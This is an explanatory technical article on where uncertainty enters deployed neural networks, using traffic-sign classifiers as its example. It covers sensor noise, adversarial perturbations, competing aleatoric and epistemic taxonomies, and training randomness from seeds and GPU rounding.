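# Sources of Uncertainty in Deployed Neural Networks: Run-Time Noise, Adversarial Perturbations and Randomness in Training

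## Where uncertainty enters a neural-network system

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Engineers use neural networks for tasks that no one has managed to write out as explicit rules, such as recognising objects in camera images. A trained network still gives some wrong answers, and its builders cannot say in advance exactly which inputs will produce them. Uncertainty here means being unsure whether a single answer is right, or whether it would have been the same if some chance event had gone differently.

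Some causes of uncertainty act while the network is in use. A camera adds electronic noise, rain blurs the scene, two processors round the same sum differently, or someone alters an object so that the network will misclassify it. Other causes act earlier, when engineers collect the training examples and a random-number generator sets the starting weights. A safeguard against one kind of error can be useless against the other. Traffic-sign recognition is a convenient example because it is a narrow task with public image collections, and errors can hurt someone.

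### From the roadside to one answer

In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) built a classifier, a network that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, here the kinds of German traffic sign. The images came from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection in which each series of 29 or 30 photographs shows one physical sign as a car drives towards it. Groß and colleagues used 522 of the 1,307 series for training and the others for calibration and testing. The benchmark doesn't record the weather, so they added artificial defects to the images, including rain, haze, darkness, motion blur and a steamed-up lens, which brought the training set to 409,440 images.

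During training, the network computes a score for each class, and a single number, the loss, measures how far those scores are from the correct answer. Classification usually uses the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the score for the correct class (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021, *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods*). A score of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and a score of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss would change if each weight were changed slightly on its own. The training program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with another random batch of images.

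When training ends, the weights stop changing. Suppose a manufacturer then installs the classifier in a fleet of cars. A camera records a frame, other software cuts out the part that contains a sign, and the network computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. The network of Groß and colleagues correctly classified 91.7% of the images in its full test set.

*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) depicts development and operation as two chains. Each runs from real situations through sensors to an interpretation, and the trained model passes from the first chain to the second. Faults can occur in development, where people labeling the training images may disagree about a half-hidden sign, or in operation, where one car's camera may be slightly out of alignment. One of the seven factors the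 paper lists involves both chains: the situations a car meets may differ from those the training images covered.

### The formula and its symbols

A short formula holds the whole history of one answer:

f(x + ν + δ; θ), with θ = A(D, s)

Here f is the network's computation, which maps the image to a chosen class. The clean image x is what a perfect camera would have recorded with nobody interfering. No one observes x on the road, but the other terms are defined relative to it. Random noise, ν (the Greek letter nu), is the change due to chance, and δ (delta) is the change an attacker makes, which is zero when there is no attacker. Any altered image equals the clean one plus some difference, so the plus signs can represent even effects that do not literally add numbers to the image, such as fog on a lens.

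The training procedure A produces the weights θ (theta) from the data D (the labelled images) and the seed s (the number that starts the random-number generator). A includes the network's architecture, the training program and settings such as the step size. According to Raschka (2024), in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, the generator controls the initial weights, the shuffling of the examples and, in many networks, dropout, which switches off a random fraction of the units at each training step. Nair (2022), in *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms*, regards the seed as an integral part of the algorithm and says researchers should report it with their results.

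The closest published counterpart to θ = A(D, s) is the "learning pipeline" of *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021), a procedure that maps a random state to a model. That single state includes the architecture, the training set and the random choices. Separating D from s lets an experimenter vary one while keeping the other fixed. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) reports experiments of this design, with each model retrained 100 times. One arm changed the training sample between runs, and the other kept the data fixed and changed only the seed. All runs used the same test set of 10,000 cases.

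The formula ignores small differences in arithmetic. Training with the same data and seed does not always produce the same weights, because numerical libraries can choose among several ways of computing the same operation and different generations of graphics processors round differently. Raschka notes that these small discrepancies can accumulate during training and lead to slightly different final weights. Rounding also affects f when a car computes an answer.

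Run-time uncertainty enters after deployment, through the input (ν and δ) or through the computation of a single answer (rounding in f). Design-phase uncertainty enters while engineers build the network, through A, D and s, and stays fixed once training ends. A trained copy is the set of weights that one training run produced, and thousands of cars may carry the same one. Instead of dividing uncertainty by when it enters, the research literature more often separates aleatoric uncertainty (chance in the data) from epistemic uncertainty (lack of knowledge). *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) describes that split as too simple for the variety of sources.

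### Chance and adversaries

A source of uncertainty can act during training or at run time, and it can be introduced deliberately or not. For example, a dirty lens and a carefully designed sticker both change the image at run time, but only the sticker is deliberate. These two distinctions give four cases.

| | Random | Chosen by an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Run time | Sensor noise: chance supplies ν | Adversarial perturbation: an attacker picks δ |
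| Design phase | Training randomness: chance enters through D and s | Tampering with training: an attacker alters D, A or θ |

The right-hand column matches the main division in the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025). An evasion attack modifies the input to a trained model; in one of NIST's examples, a vision system mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. A poisoning attack happens during training, when the attacker may control some of the images, their labels, the model's parameters or the code. An attacker could poison the sign classifier by adding mislabelled stop signs to D, or by supplying the manufacturer with a ready-made network with altered weights. NIST's taxonomy excludes failures that involve no attacker, so the left-hand column belongs largely to a different body of research.

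Random noise has a probability distribution, at least in principle. An engineer can photograph a grey card a thousand times, measure how the pixel values scatter, and estimate the probability that the noise changes the answer. If y stands for the correct class, that probability is

Pr[f(x + ν; θ) ≠ y].

No such measurement exists for δ. An attacker looks for a change that works, and looks for another if the manufacturer blocks it, so the changes have no natural frequency, and past attacks provide little information about how often future ones will occur or what form they will take. Researchers instead define a set S of changes that the attacker could make and consider the worst one. In the notation of Li and colleagues, the attacker looks for the δ in S that maximizes the loss L(θ, x + δ, y). The gradient is useful here too. Taken with respect to the pixel values, with the weights held fixed,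 it shows in which direction to change each pixel to raise the loss.

Defining S requires a measure of the size of a change, and two are common. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 size is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A 32-by-32-pixel image with three colour values per pixel has 3,072 values, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing every value by 0.01 gives an L-infinity size of 0.01 and an L2 size of about 0.55. Changing one value by 0.55 gives the same L2 size, but an L-infinity size 55 times as large. Li and colleagues, among others, normalise the L2 size by the number of dimensions, so L2 sizes from different papers are not always comparable. S usually contains every change with an L-infinity size of at most ε (epsilon), the perturbation budget. The budget is part of the threat model, the stated assumptions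 about what an attacker knows and can change.

The same small image shows why a probability would mislead. Suppose that the loss is equally sensitive to each of the 3,072 numbers, so that moving any one of them by ε changes the loss by one unit. An attacker who moves every number by ε in the direction that raises the loss increases it by 3,072 units. If noise moves every number by ε in a random direction, the increases and decreases mostly cancel, and the loss is as likely to fall as to rise, typically by about 55 units (the square root of 3,072). Real networks respond less evenly, but it can still be easy for an attacker to find a change that noise would practically never produce. A low error rate under noise is therefore no evidence that a network is safe under attack.

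The objection to worst-case analysis is that most cars are not under attack most of the time. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, adopt the view from earlier work that random uncertainty is in many cases the more realistic model. This is fair for ordinary weather and sensor noise, but it requires a distribution for the noise. *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* (2020) states that this distribution must be known or "sufficiently well-modeled". Whether the random or the worst-case model fits depends on whether anyone has both a motive and the means to choose the change to the image, which cannot be determined from the image alone.

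### What the timing changes

Sensor noise changes from frame to frame. Randomness in training affects the network only once, before any car ships, and the result is the same in every car that uses that trained network.

Suppose the classifier misclassifies 1% of frames, independently, and the car takes a majority vote over five frames of the same sign. The vote can fail only if at least three frames are wrong. There are ten ways to pick three wrong frames out of five, each with probability 0.01³ × 0.99², and the cases with four or five wrong frames add very little. The total is about 0.00001, or one failure in 100,000 signs.

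Suppose a second classifier reads 99% of signs correctly in every frame and misreads the other 1% in every frame, because of how this copy's training happened to turn out. On a test set of single images, it has the same 99% accuracy as the first classifier. Voting doesn't help, because the classifier misreads those signs in all five frames. Its error rate stays at 1%, about a thousand times that of the first classifier after voting. If a thousand cars with this copy pass one of those signs, all of them will misread it.

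Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which supposedly redundant parts all fail at once because they share the cause. Five frames provide five separate checks against the noise in each frame, but they count as only one check against an error in the weights, because the same weights process all five.

Real frames lie between these two extremes. Groß and colleagues measured how much voting helps on series of ten images. The classifier got 7.89% of single frames wrong. A running majority vote, with ties going to the most recent answer, cut the error rate to 5.57% on average over the ten steps and to 3.69% at the tenth. Part of the drop by the tenth step occurs because the sign appears larger in later frames and is easier to classify. If errors had been independent across frames, at a rate of 7.89% each, five or more of the ten frames would have been wrong in only about 0.05% of series.

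Groß and colleagues attribute the gap to surroundings that stay constant or change slowly and so cause systematic mistakes. They built this persistence into their test images by giving each series one weather and lens condition and letting only motion blur and artificial backlight vary from frame to frame. When they multiplied the error probabilities of successive frames, which is valid for independent events, the result was overconfident at almost every level. Their experiment does not show how much of the dependence comes from persistent conditions such as a dirty lens and how much from traffic signs that this network tends to misread. The difference matters for a fleet running the same network, because all its cars would tend to misread the same signs, whereas a dirty lens affects only one car.

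In Phoenix in December 2023, two driverless cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, collided a few minutes apart with the same pickup truck, which a tow truck was pulling backwards. Waymo (2024) attributed both collisions to the same wrong prediction of how the pickup would move, caused by the odd angle between the two trucks. The cars had separate cameras and separate sensor noise, but these differences did not prevent the second collision. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, filed with the US road-safety regulator, accordingly lists the affected component as all driving software before the release of 20 December 2023.

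Later recalls had the same reach. Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 because the software could fail to recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways. The regulator estimated that all of the recalled vehicles had the fault, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026 over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals. These accounts establish faults in shared software but do not trace the faults to chance in training, and hand-written code copied to every car would fail in the same way.

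Sharing also lets a single update correct the whole fleet, but every car then shares any flaw in that update. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a federal inquiry into whether an update from late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the fix.

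## Competing classifications of uncertainty

Training a sign classifier on more photographs can help it read a rare sign, but cannot restore detail that rain has hidden from the camera. An engineer deciding whether to collect more data therefore needs to know which kind of uncertainty the classifier has. Researchers have published many overlapping schemes for classifying uncertainty. These sometimes define the same term differently, and they serve different purposes, such as choosing which images to label next or arguing that a car is safe enough to sell.

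### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The most common scheme divides uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic, terms taken from an old debate about probability. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* describes the aleatoric view as treating a probability as the stable frequency of an event, and the epistemic view as treating it as a degree of belief. Later writers applied the terms to predictions. For a model that predicts an outcome Y from an input x, the paper defines aleatoric uncertainty as Var(Y | x), the variance of the true outcome among all cases with the same x. All other uncertainty about the prediction is epistemic.

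When the prediction is a number, its average squared error has three parts:

average squared error = Var(Y | x) + Var(ŷ) + bias²

Here ŷ is the model's prediction and Var(ŷ) measures how much it varies from one training set to another. The bias is the gap between the average prediction and the true average. The choice of model does not affect Var(Y | x). More training data usually reduce Var(ŷ), but the bias remains if the model is too simple to represent the true relationship.

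A classifier outputs a probability for each class, so researchers often measure its uncertainty by entropy. Entropy is zero when one class has probability 1, and it is one bit when two classes have probability 1/2 each. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, quote a formula from earlier work that splits it:

H(y) = E[H(y | θ)] + I(y; θ)

The total uncertainty, H(y), is the entropy of the average prediction over many plausible sets of weights θ. The average entropy of the individual predictions, E[H(y | θ)], represents aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information I(y; θ) measures how much the predictions disagree and represents epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two trained copies of a network process the same image. If both assign probability 1/2 to "stop" and 1/2 to "give way", the total is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If one copy assigns probability 1 to "stop" and the other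 assigns probability 1 to "give way", the average is still 1/2 for each, but each copy's own entropy is zero, so the whole bit is epistemic.

The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is useful in active learning, where engineers choose which unlabelled examples to send to human labellers. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* cites experiments in which labelling examples with high epistemic uncertainty improved a model more than labelling random ones, while adding examples with high aleatoric uncertainty did not help.

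What counts as aleatoric depends on what the camera records. Suppose two equally common signs differ only in colour, and code them as 0 and 1. With a greyscale camera, telling them apart is a coin toss, and Var(Y | x) is 0.25. With a colour camera it is zero. If Z stands for whatever the input leaves out, the general rule is

Var(Y | x) = E[Var(Y | x, Z)] + E[bias(x, Z)²],

where bias(x, Z) is the error in the average prediction that comes from ignoring Z. In the colour example the bias term accounts for the entire 0.25. The paper concludes that the two kinds of uncertainty can be told apart only relative to a particular model and particular data.

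### Schemes for automated driving

A car can also meet things that its designers never considered. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, a 2020 conference paper by Bosch engineers Gansch and Adee, adds a type called ontological uncertainty to cover them. Its example is a universe of two planets. Recording the planets' positions many times gives the probability of finding a planet in a given region, and the spread of those positions is aleatory uncertainty (the paper's form of "aleatoric"). The probabilities are slightly wrong because the observations are limited, and that error is epistemic uncertainty. If an unsuspected third planet pulls the other two off course, the uncertainty is ontological, because the model lacks something that exists.

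Their road example is a camera system designed to recognise cars and pedestrians. The engineers expect a car with probability 0.6, a pedestrian with probability 0.3 and an unknown object with probability 0.1. When the object is a car, the system outputs "car" with probability 0.9, "pedestrian" with 0.005 and "none" with 0.045. The remaining 0.05 belongs to the entry "car/pedestrian", which the system never outputs. This 0.05 represents the engineers' ignorance of how well the system performs, so the true rate of correct answers could lie between 0.90 and 0.95.

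Gansch and Adee use the type of uncertainty to choose countermeasures. Further observation reduces epistemic uncertainty, while ontological uncertainty calls for a new analysis of the domain and a larger model. They concede that the boundary between the two is blurred and suggest using the degree of surprise as a rough guide. The boundary is blurred in their own example, since engineers who have reserved a probability of 0.1 for unknown objects are no longer completely ignorant of them.

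*Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018) describes three layers of uncertainty that Kläs and Vollmer had proposed. Model fit covers the limitations of the trained model itself. Engineers estimate this uncertainty from the model's error rate on test data. Data quality covers the extra uncertainty from inputs recorded in poor conditions, such as bad light or low resolution. If a classifier misreads 2% of clear images and 10% of rainy ones, data quality accounts for the additional eight percentage points. Scope compliance is the likelihood that the model is operating where its builders intended. Kläs's example of a scope is all valid traffic signs in Germany as seen from passenger cars in 2016. Test results from that scope give no statistical guarantee of the model's performance on American roads.

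The layers help engineers estimate how uncertain a particular answer is. For example, low image resolution helps predict whether a classifier will be wrong about a sign, even though it does not help identify the sign. Training may discard such information because it does not improve the answers, so Kläs discusses estimating uncertainty with a separate model.

Czarnecki and Salay wanted evidence for safety requirements, and their seven factors cover both development and operation:

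- F1, conceptual uncertainty: people disagree about what the concept covers, for example whether a speed limit on the back of a lorry is a traffic sign.
- F2, development situation and scenario coverage: the training and test images miss some situations or contain too few of them.
- F3, situation or scenario uncertainty: distance, darkness or an obstacle hides part of the object.
- F4, sensor properties: resolution, noise, calibration and placement limit what the camera records.
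- F5, labelling uncertainty: people label images differently or make mistakes.
- F6, model uncertainty: nobody knows exactly what the network has learned or how it will decide.
- F7, operational domain uncertainty: the situations or sensors in use may differ from those in training.

The seven factors influence one another, so engineers cannot treat them as separate amounts and add them up. A vague concept (F1) makes labellers disagree more (F5), and poor coverage (F2) increases model uncertainty (F6). Czarnecki and Salay recommend assessing F3, F4, F6 and F7 in operation as well as during development. The list includes F6, which comes from training, because its effect depends on the image the network is processing.

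Two broader schemes include many of the same sources of uncertainty. *A survey of uncertainty in deep neural networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi et al., 2023) lists five factors: variability in real-world situations, measurement error, errors in the network's structure, errors in the training procedure, and unknown data. It classes only measurement error as aleatoric. *Standardizing the Probabilistic Sources of Uncertainty for the sake of Safety Deep Learning* (Brando, Serra et al., 2023) separates three probabilities. Domain uncertainty concerns how probable the new input is given the training inputs, epistemic uncertainty which models fit the data, and aleatoric uncertainty how much the outcome varies once the input and the model are fixed.

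### Training procedure and training sample

All these schemes put training randomness in the same category as some other kind of uncertainty. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2023) divides epistemic uncertainty further, into three parts, for networks that predict a number. Procedural variability is the difference between one network's prediction and the average prediction of many networks trained on the same data with different random choices. Data variability is the difference between that average and the value it would approach with unlimited data. Model approximation error is the difference between that value and the best possible prediction.

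In the formula θ = A(D, s), the seed s causes procedural variability and the sampled data D cause data variability. An ensemble, which combines several trained copies, reduces only the procedural part. For the average of m independently trained copies,

variance = data variance + (procedural variance) / m.

If the data variance is 4 and the procedural variance is 6, one copy has a variance of 10 and the average of five copies has a variance of 5.2. Adding more copies never brings the variance of the average below 4. The rule applies to averaged numbers, but majority votes between classes may not follow it exactly.

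An earlier draft, *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2021), describes a practical use for separating training noise from data noise. If training noise contributes more, effort should go into training before further data collection. The draft assumed that the two parts were uncorrelated. Huang, Lam and Zhang later called this assumption too restrictive in practice, and their 2023 paper treats the parts as dependent.

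Huang and colleagues treat the approximation error as negligible if the network is wide enough. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* disputes this common assumption because the assumption requires the input to include every relevant feature, measured without error.

### Four signs in every scheme

None of these papers works through all four cases below, so the table involves some judgement. In the last row, aleatoric uncertainty means Var(Y | x), and all other uncertainty is epistemic.

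| Scheme | Sign blurred by rain | Sign with an adversarial sticker | Foreign sign absent from training | Two trained copies disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric, epistemic (usual meaning) | Aleatoric if rain hides detail; epistemic if training lacked rain | Neither fits well | Epistemic | Epistemic |
| Aleatory, epistemic, ontological | Mostly aleatory | Ontological until designers consider stickers, then epistemic | Ontological if designers overlooked it | Epistemic |
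| Model fit, data quality, scope compliance | Data quality | Scope compliance or data quality, depending on the stated scope | Scope compliance | Model fit |
| Factors F1 to F7 | F3; F4 for drops on the lens; F7 if training lacked rain | None, because security lies outside the scheme | F2 in development, F7 in operation | F6 |
| Five factors | Real-world variability or measurement error | None | Unknown data | Training procedure |
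| Domain, epistemic, aleatoric | Aleatoric; domain if such images are rare | Domain, if the image looks unusual | Domain | Epistemic |
| Approximation, data, procedural | Outside the split, except for a shortage of rainy images (data) | No separate term | No clear place, because the split assumes inputs like the training data | Procedural if only the seed differs; data if the samples differ |
| Conditional variance and remainder | Aleatoric | Epistemic, by subtraction | Epistemic | Epistemic |

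Rain has two entries in several rows because it both hides detail and changes the kind of image the network receives. Training on more rainy images can lower the error rate, and any error that remains is aleatoric for this camera.

The foreign sign raises the different question of who lacks the knowledge. A network whose list of classes omits the sign cannot name it correctly, whatever its weights, but its designers may know the sign well. If they deliberately limited the car to German roads, they were not ignorant of foreign signs. Gansch and Adee would call this restriction uncertainty prevention, which works only as long as the car stays in Germany.

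### Timing and type

Run-time uncertainty is not always aleatoric, and design-phase uncertainty is not always epistemic. Sensor noise and a shortage of training images fit that pairing, but label noise arises in the design phase and is aleatoric. If labellers mark 5% of the images of one sign wrongly, at random, the mistakes happen before training ends but are still a matter of chance. Gawlikowski and colleagues include false labels in measurement error, their one aleatoric factor, and *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on adjusting both kinds of estimate, also gives label noise as an example of aleatoric uncertainty. Checking 100 labels would give the error rate to within about two percentage points, and checking 10,000 would give it to within about 0.2, but the rate would still be 5%.

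Wrong labels also affect the network's weights. Huang and colleagues include errors from noisy data in epistemic uncertainty, so one wrong label can contribute to both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

An unfamiliar scene is a counterexample in the other direction, because it introduces a lack of knowledge at run time. If the scene contains a foreign sign that engineers could have photographed for the training set, the gap arguably dates from the design phase. But some signs do not exist until after the training images are chosen. Kläs reports that Germany introduced, changed or deprecated more than 40 traffic signs in 2017, and a training set from 2016 could not have included photographs of the new ones in use.

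Physicists have a similar pair of terms, statistical and systematic uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) argues that those terms describe the source of an uncertainty, whereas "aleatoric" and "epistemic" describe its nature, so readers should not equate the two pairs. By the same reasoning, when an uncertainty enters does not determine whether it is aleatoric or epistemic.

### Why an attack fits neither word

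*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* defines epistemic uncertainty as all uncertainty that is not aleatoric. An adversarial sticker on a sign need not remove any information from the image. If people can still read the sign without doubt, Var(Y | x) is zero, so any remaining uncertainty is epistemic under this definition. It is not aleatoric in the usual sense either, because an attacker's choices have no natural frequency.

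The argument for calling adversarial uncertainty epistemic is better. A better-trained network might give the right answer where this one gives a wrong one, so the fault lies in what the network has learned. But "lack of knowledge" is an odd description when the manufacturer has all the weights and can calculate the network's answer to any given sticker. The manufacturer does not know which sticker will appear, and more photographs of ordinary signs do not reveal this, since the attacker may choose the sticker after the next round of training.

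Measuring disagreement between trained copies of a network does not reliably reveal adversarial errors, because an attacker can search for a sticker that makes every copy give the same wrong class a probability close to 1. If the search succeeds, the average entropy and the mutual information are both close to zero, so the wrong answer appears certain on both measures.

The classification schemes mostly leave out adversarial attacks. Gawlikowski and colleagues name sensitivity to such attacks among the main obstacles to using neural networks in safety-critical work, but none of their five factors behind uncertainty includes an attacker. Czarnecki and Salay refer to existing security standards for vulnerabilities and limit their own framework to inadequate perception. For an adversarial sticker, stating a threat model is more useful than choosing between "aleatoric" and "epistemic".

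### The dispute over the two terms

Kirchhof and colleagues count seven schools of thought on what "aleatoric" and "epistemic" mean, and show that some contradict each other. They focus mainly on chatbots, but the contradictions appear even in simple classification tasks.

Two definitions of epistemic uncertainty can rank the same pair of situations in opposite orders. Suppose a model has to estimate the probability that a sign is a stop sign, and training has left only two equally credible values, 0 and 1. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between the credible values, measured by mutual information, it is at its maximum of one bit. If it depends on how many values remain credible, it is close to its minimum. Now suppose that training has ruled nothing out and every value from 0 to 1 is equally credible. Uncertainty is then at its maximum under the second definition, but the mutual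 information is only about 0.28 bits. A third definition uses the input's distance from the training examples, so its ranking of the two situations depends on where those examples are.

"Aleatoric" is also defined inconsistently. A straight line fitted to curved data leaves some error, however much data is collected. People who define aleatoric uncertainty within a chosen class of models include this error because no straight line can remove it, while others exclude it because a curve could remove it.

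Measurements also fail to separate the two types cleanly. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) in which aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. The aleatoric estimates were about as good as the epistemic ones at detecting unfamiliar inputs, a task usually associated with epistemic uncertainty. Poor estimators could produce such correlations even if the concepts are distinct, but the results show that an engineer cannot rely on an estimate labelled "epistemic" to reflect only missing knowledge.

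*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) raises a mathematical objection by constructing a case with no noise and two equally probable possibilities. Further data from deployment never reveal which one is true, although a single observation of another kind would. Similarly, if a foreign road sign could have either of two meanings, no number of German photographs would show which is correct, but the foreign highway code would. The mutual-information formula classes all of this uncertainty as epistemic, yet more training data removes none of it. A classification therefore cannot define epistemic uncertainty both by this formula and as the uncertainty that more training data removes.

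Procedural variability is also hard to classify under the second definition. Huang and colleagues class it as epistemic but note that it remains even with infinite data. Training more copies of the network and averaging them reduces it.

Researchers disagree even on the plainer labels. Gawlikowski and colleagues use "data uncertainty" as another name for aleatoric uncertainty, while Brando and colleagues list it as a name for domain uncertainty, their term for a mismatch between new and old inputs. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) notes that physicists usually connect epistemic uncertainty with their understanding of the underlying physics, while machine-learning researchers usually connect it with the parameters left after training. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes the confusion to using two terms for more than two concepts and proposes an account based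 on decision theory instead.

Researchers who keep the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" accept much of this criticism. JUCAL says its descriptions of them are meant to guide intuition and are not precise mathematical definitions. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, keeps the distinction but acknowledges doubts that the two kinds of uncertainty can be cleanly separated in large models. According to *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025), the distinction is unambiguous only within a stated model. For example, the uncertainty in a coin toss is aleatoric until someone knows the coin's physical state well enough to predict the result.

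A broader definition also avoids the mathematical objection. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* describes epistemic uncertainty as reducible in principle by more data, better modelling or better theory. Looking up the foreign sign would then count as reducing it, even though adding more German photographs would not. But under this definition, an engineer who knows that uncertainty is epistemic can no longer tell from that whether collecting more training data will help.

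Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the terms, which they consider useful for conveying the rough aim of a method and for choosing training examples, but they ask authors to state their definition and purpose each time. They also report the view of Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) that modellers use the labels to say which uncertainties they intend to reduce. On that view, a manufacturer can call the blur from rain epistemic if it plans to fit better cameras, and aleatoric if it has to keep its present ones.

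## Randomness in training

A manufacturer that trains its sign classifier twice gets two different copies, even if it doesn't change the program or the images. The copies usually have almost the same accuracy on test images but make different mistakes. Their churn is the share of inputs on which they disagree, and it can be much larger than the difference in their accuracy. For example, if each copy misreads 500 of 10,000 test images and they misread none of the same images, their accuracy is equal but they disagree on 1,000 images, a churn of 10%.

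### The random choices, in order

Randomness first arises when engineers collect the data D. Another month of driving would have produced different photographs, and other labellers would have made different mistakes. Collecting everything a second time is usually too expensive, so researchers imitate it by resampling. To make a bootstrap sample, a program draws N examples at random from a set of N, putting each one back before the next draw. The resulting sample contains some examples several times and leaves out about 37% of the set.

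Jahn and Siebert (2022), in *Engineering the Neural Automatic Passenger Counter*, treated the choice of data as one more setting to test. Their network counts people getting on and off buses and trains, using video from above the doors. After months of adjusting the usual settings with mostly inconclusive results, they tried 320 combinations of video group (one of four), number of training videos, seed for the initial weights and seed for the other random choices.

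The remaining sources of randomness act once the data set is complete. The training program draws the initial weights, typically from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. They must be random because units that started with identical weights would receive identical gradients and stay identical. The program then shuffles the images, often again before every epoch (one full pass through the training set), and works through them in small batches. Each batch changes the weights, so the effect of an image depends on which images came before it.

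Augmentation randomly alters each image every time the program uses it, for example by shifting or mirroring it, to add variety to a limited set of photographs. Mirroring suits photographs of animals, but it would turn a "keep left" sign into a "keep right" sign. Dropout, if the engineers use it, adds more randomness by switching off randomly chosen units at every training step.

All the random draws after data collection come from the random-number generator, so its seed fixes them. The seed does not fix the last source of randomness, which is the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers.

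### Addition in a different order

In exact arithmetic the order of addition makes no difference. A computer rounds after each operation, and then the order can matter. The 32-bit number format common in neural-network training keeps about seven significant decimal digits, and near 100,000,000 the numbers it can represent are 8 apart. The sum 100,000,000 + 1 therefore rounds back to 100,000,000, which gives

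(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0.

Reordering the same three numbers gives

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

A graphics processor speeds up a long sum by dividing it among many small units working in parallel. If it adds the partial results as they arrive, their order can change from run to run, which changes the rounding. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (Morin and Willetts, 2020) attributes the differences it found between networks trained with identical seeds to this effect.

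The error in a single operation is small. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured a difference of 0.003% in one test of cuDNN, a widely used library of neural-network operations for graphics processors. Engineers can make cuDNN repeat its results exactly, which reduces its speed by roughly 15%, but they cannot use a seed to reproduce one particular order of addition. Rounding also varies when a finished network computes an answer, but in training each step starts from the result of the previous one, so a difference can grow over thousands of steps.

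### Varying one source at a time

To compare the sources of randomness, Summers and Dinneen gave each one its own seed, varied that seed over 100 training runs and held the others constant. They kept cuDNN in its repeatable mode except when testing cuDNN itself. The network was a 14-layer ResNet, a common type of image classifier. The images came from CIFAR-10, a public set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. Average accuracy was about 90%.

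| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Average churn |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| cuDNN arithmetic | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One weight, by the smallest possible step | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Each source alone produced nearly as much variation as all four together. The standard deviations are uncertain by 0.01 or 0.02, so most of the differences between rows could be due to chance. For the last row, Summers and Dinneen changed one weight in the first layer to the next number the 32-bit format can represent, a difference of about 6 × 10⁻¹¹. This produced almost as much churn as redrawing every initial weight.

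This experiment did not cover dropout. Summers and Dinneen tested a form of it, along with other random operations, in a small language model. Varying these operations alone gave a churn of 17.3%, the same as varying the initial weights alone, and varying both gave 17.4%. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found a similar pattern when they averaged several language models. Changing only the initial weights, or only the data order, gave most of the benefit of changing both.

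If the sources acted independently, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) would add up. The four sources in the table would then give a standard deviation of

√(0.23² + 0.25² + 0.23² + 0.22²) ≈ 0.47 percentage points.

The measured value is 0.26.

### How a tiny change grows

Summers and Dinneen attribute the result to instability in the training process. In one pair of runs, the networks initially differed only in a single weight, which was −0.0066514308 in one and −0.0066514313 in the other. Their accuracies were 25.74% and 25.56% after one epoch, and 41.27% and 30.85% after three. Both networks ended with an accuracy of about 90%, but with substantially different weights.

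The altered weight slightly changes the network's scores, which affect the gradient for the other weights. After the next step many weights differ a little, and these differences affect the following step. Suppose, for illustration, that the gap doubles at every step. A gap of 6 × 10⁻¹¹ passes 0.01, a substantial change for a weight of this size, after 28 steps, and a gap a million times larger passes it after 8. Training took about 49,000 steps, so this 20-step difference has almost no effect on the result.

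The same reasoning explains why the effects are not additive. Once two runs have drifted as far apart as two unrelated runs, another disturbance cannot separate them much further, just as a second shuffle does not make a well-shuffled pack of cards more random. This reasoning also fits an earlier finding, cited in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026), that removing the randomness from one component of the hardware or software does little to reduce the overall variation.

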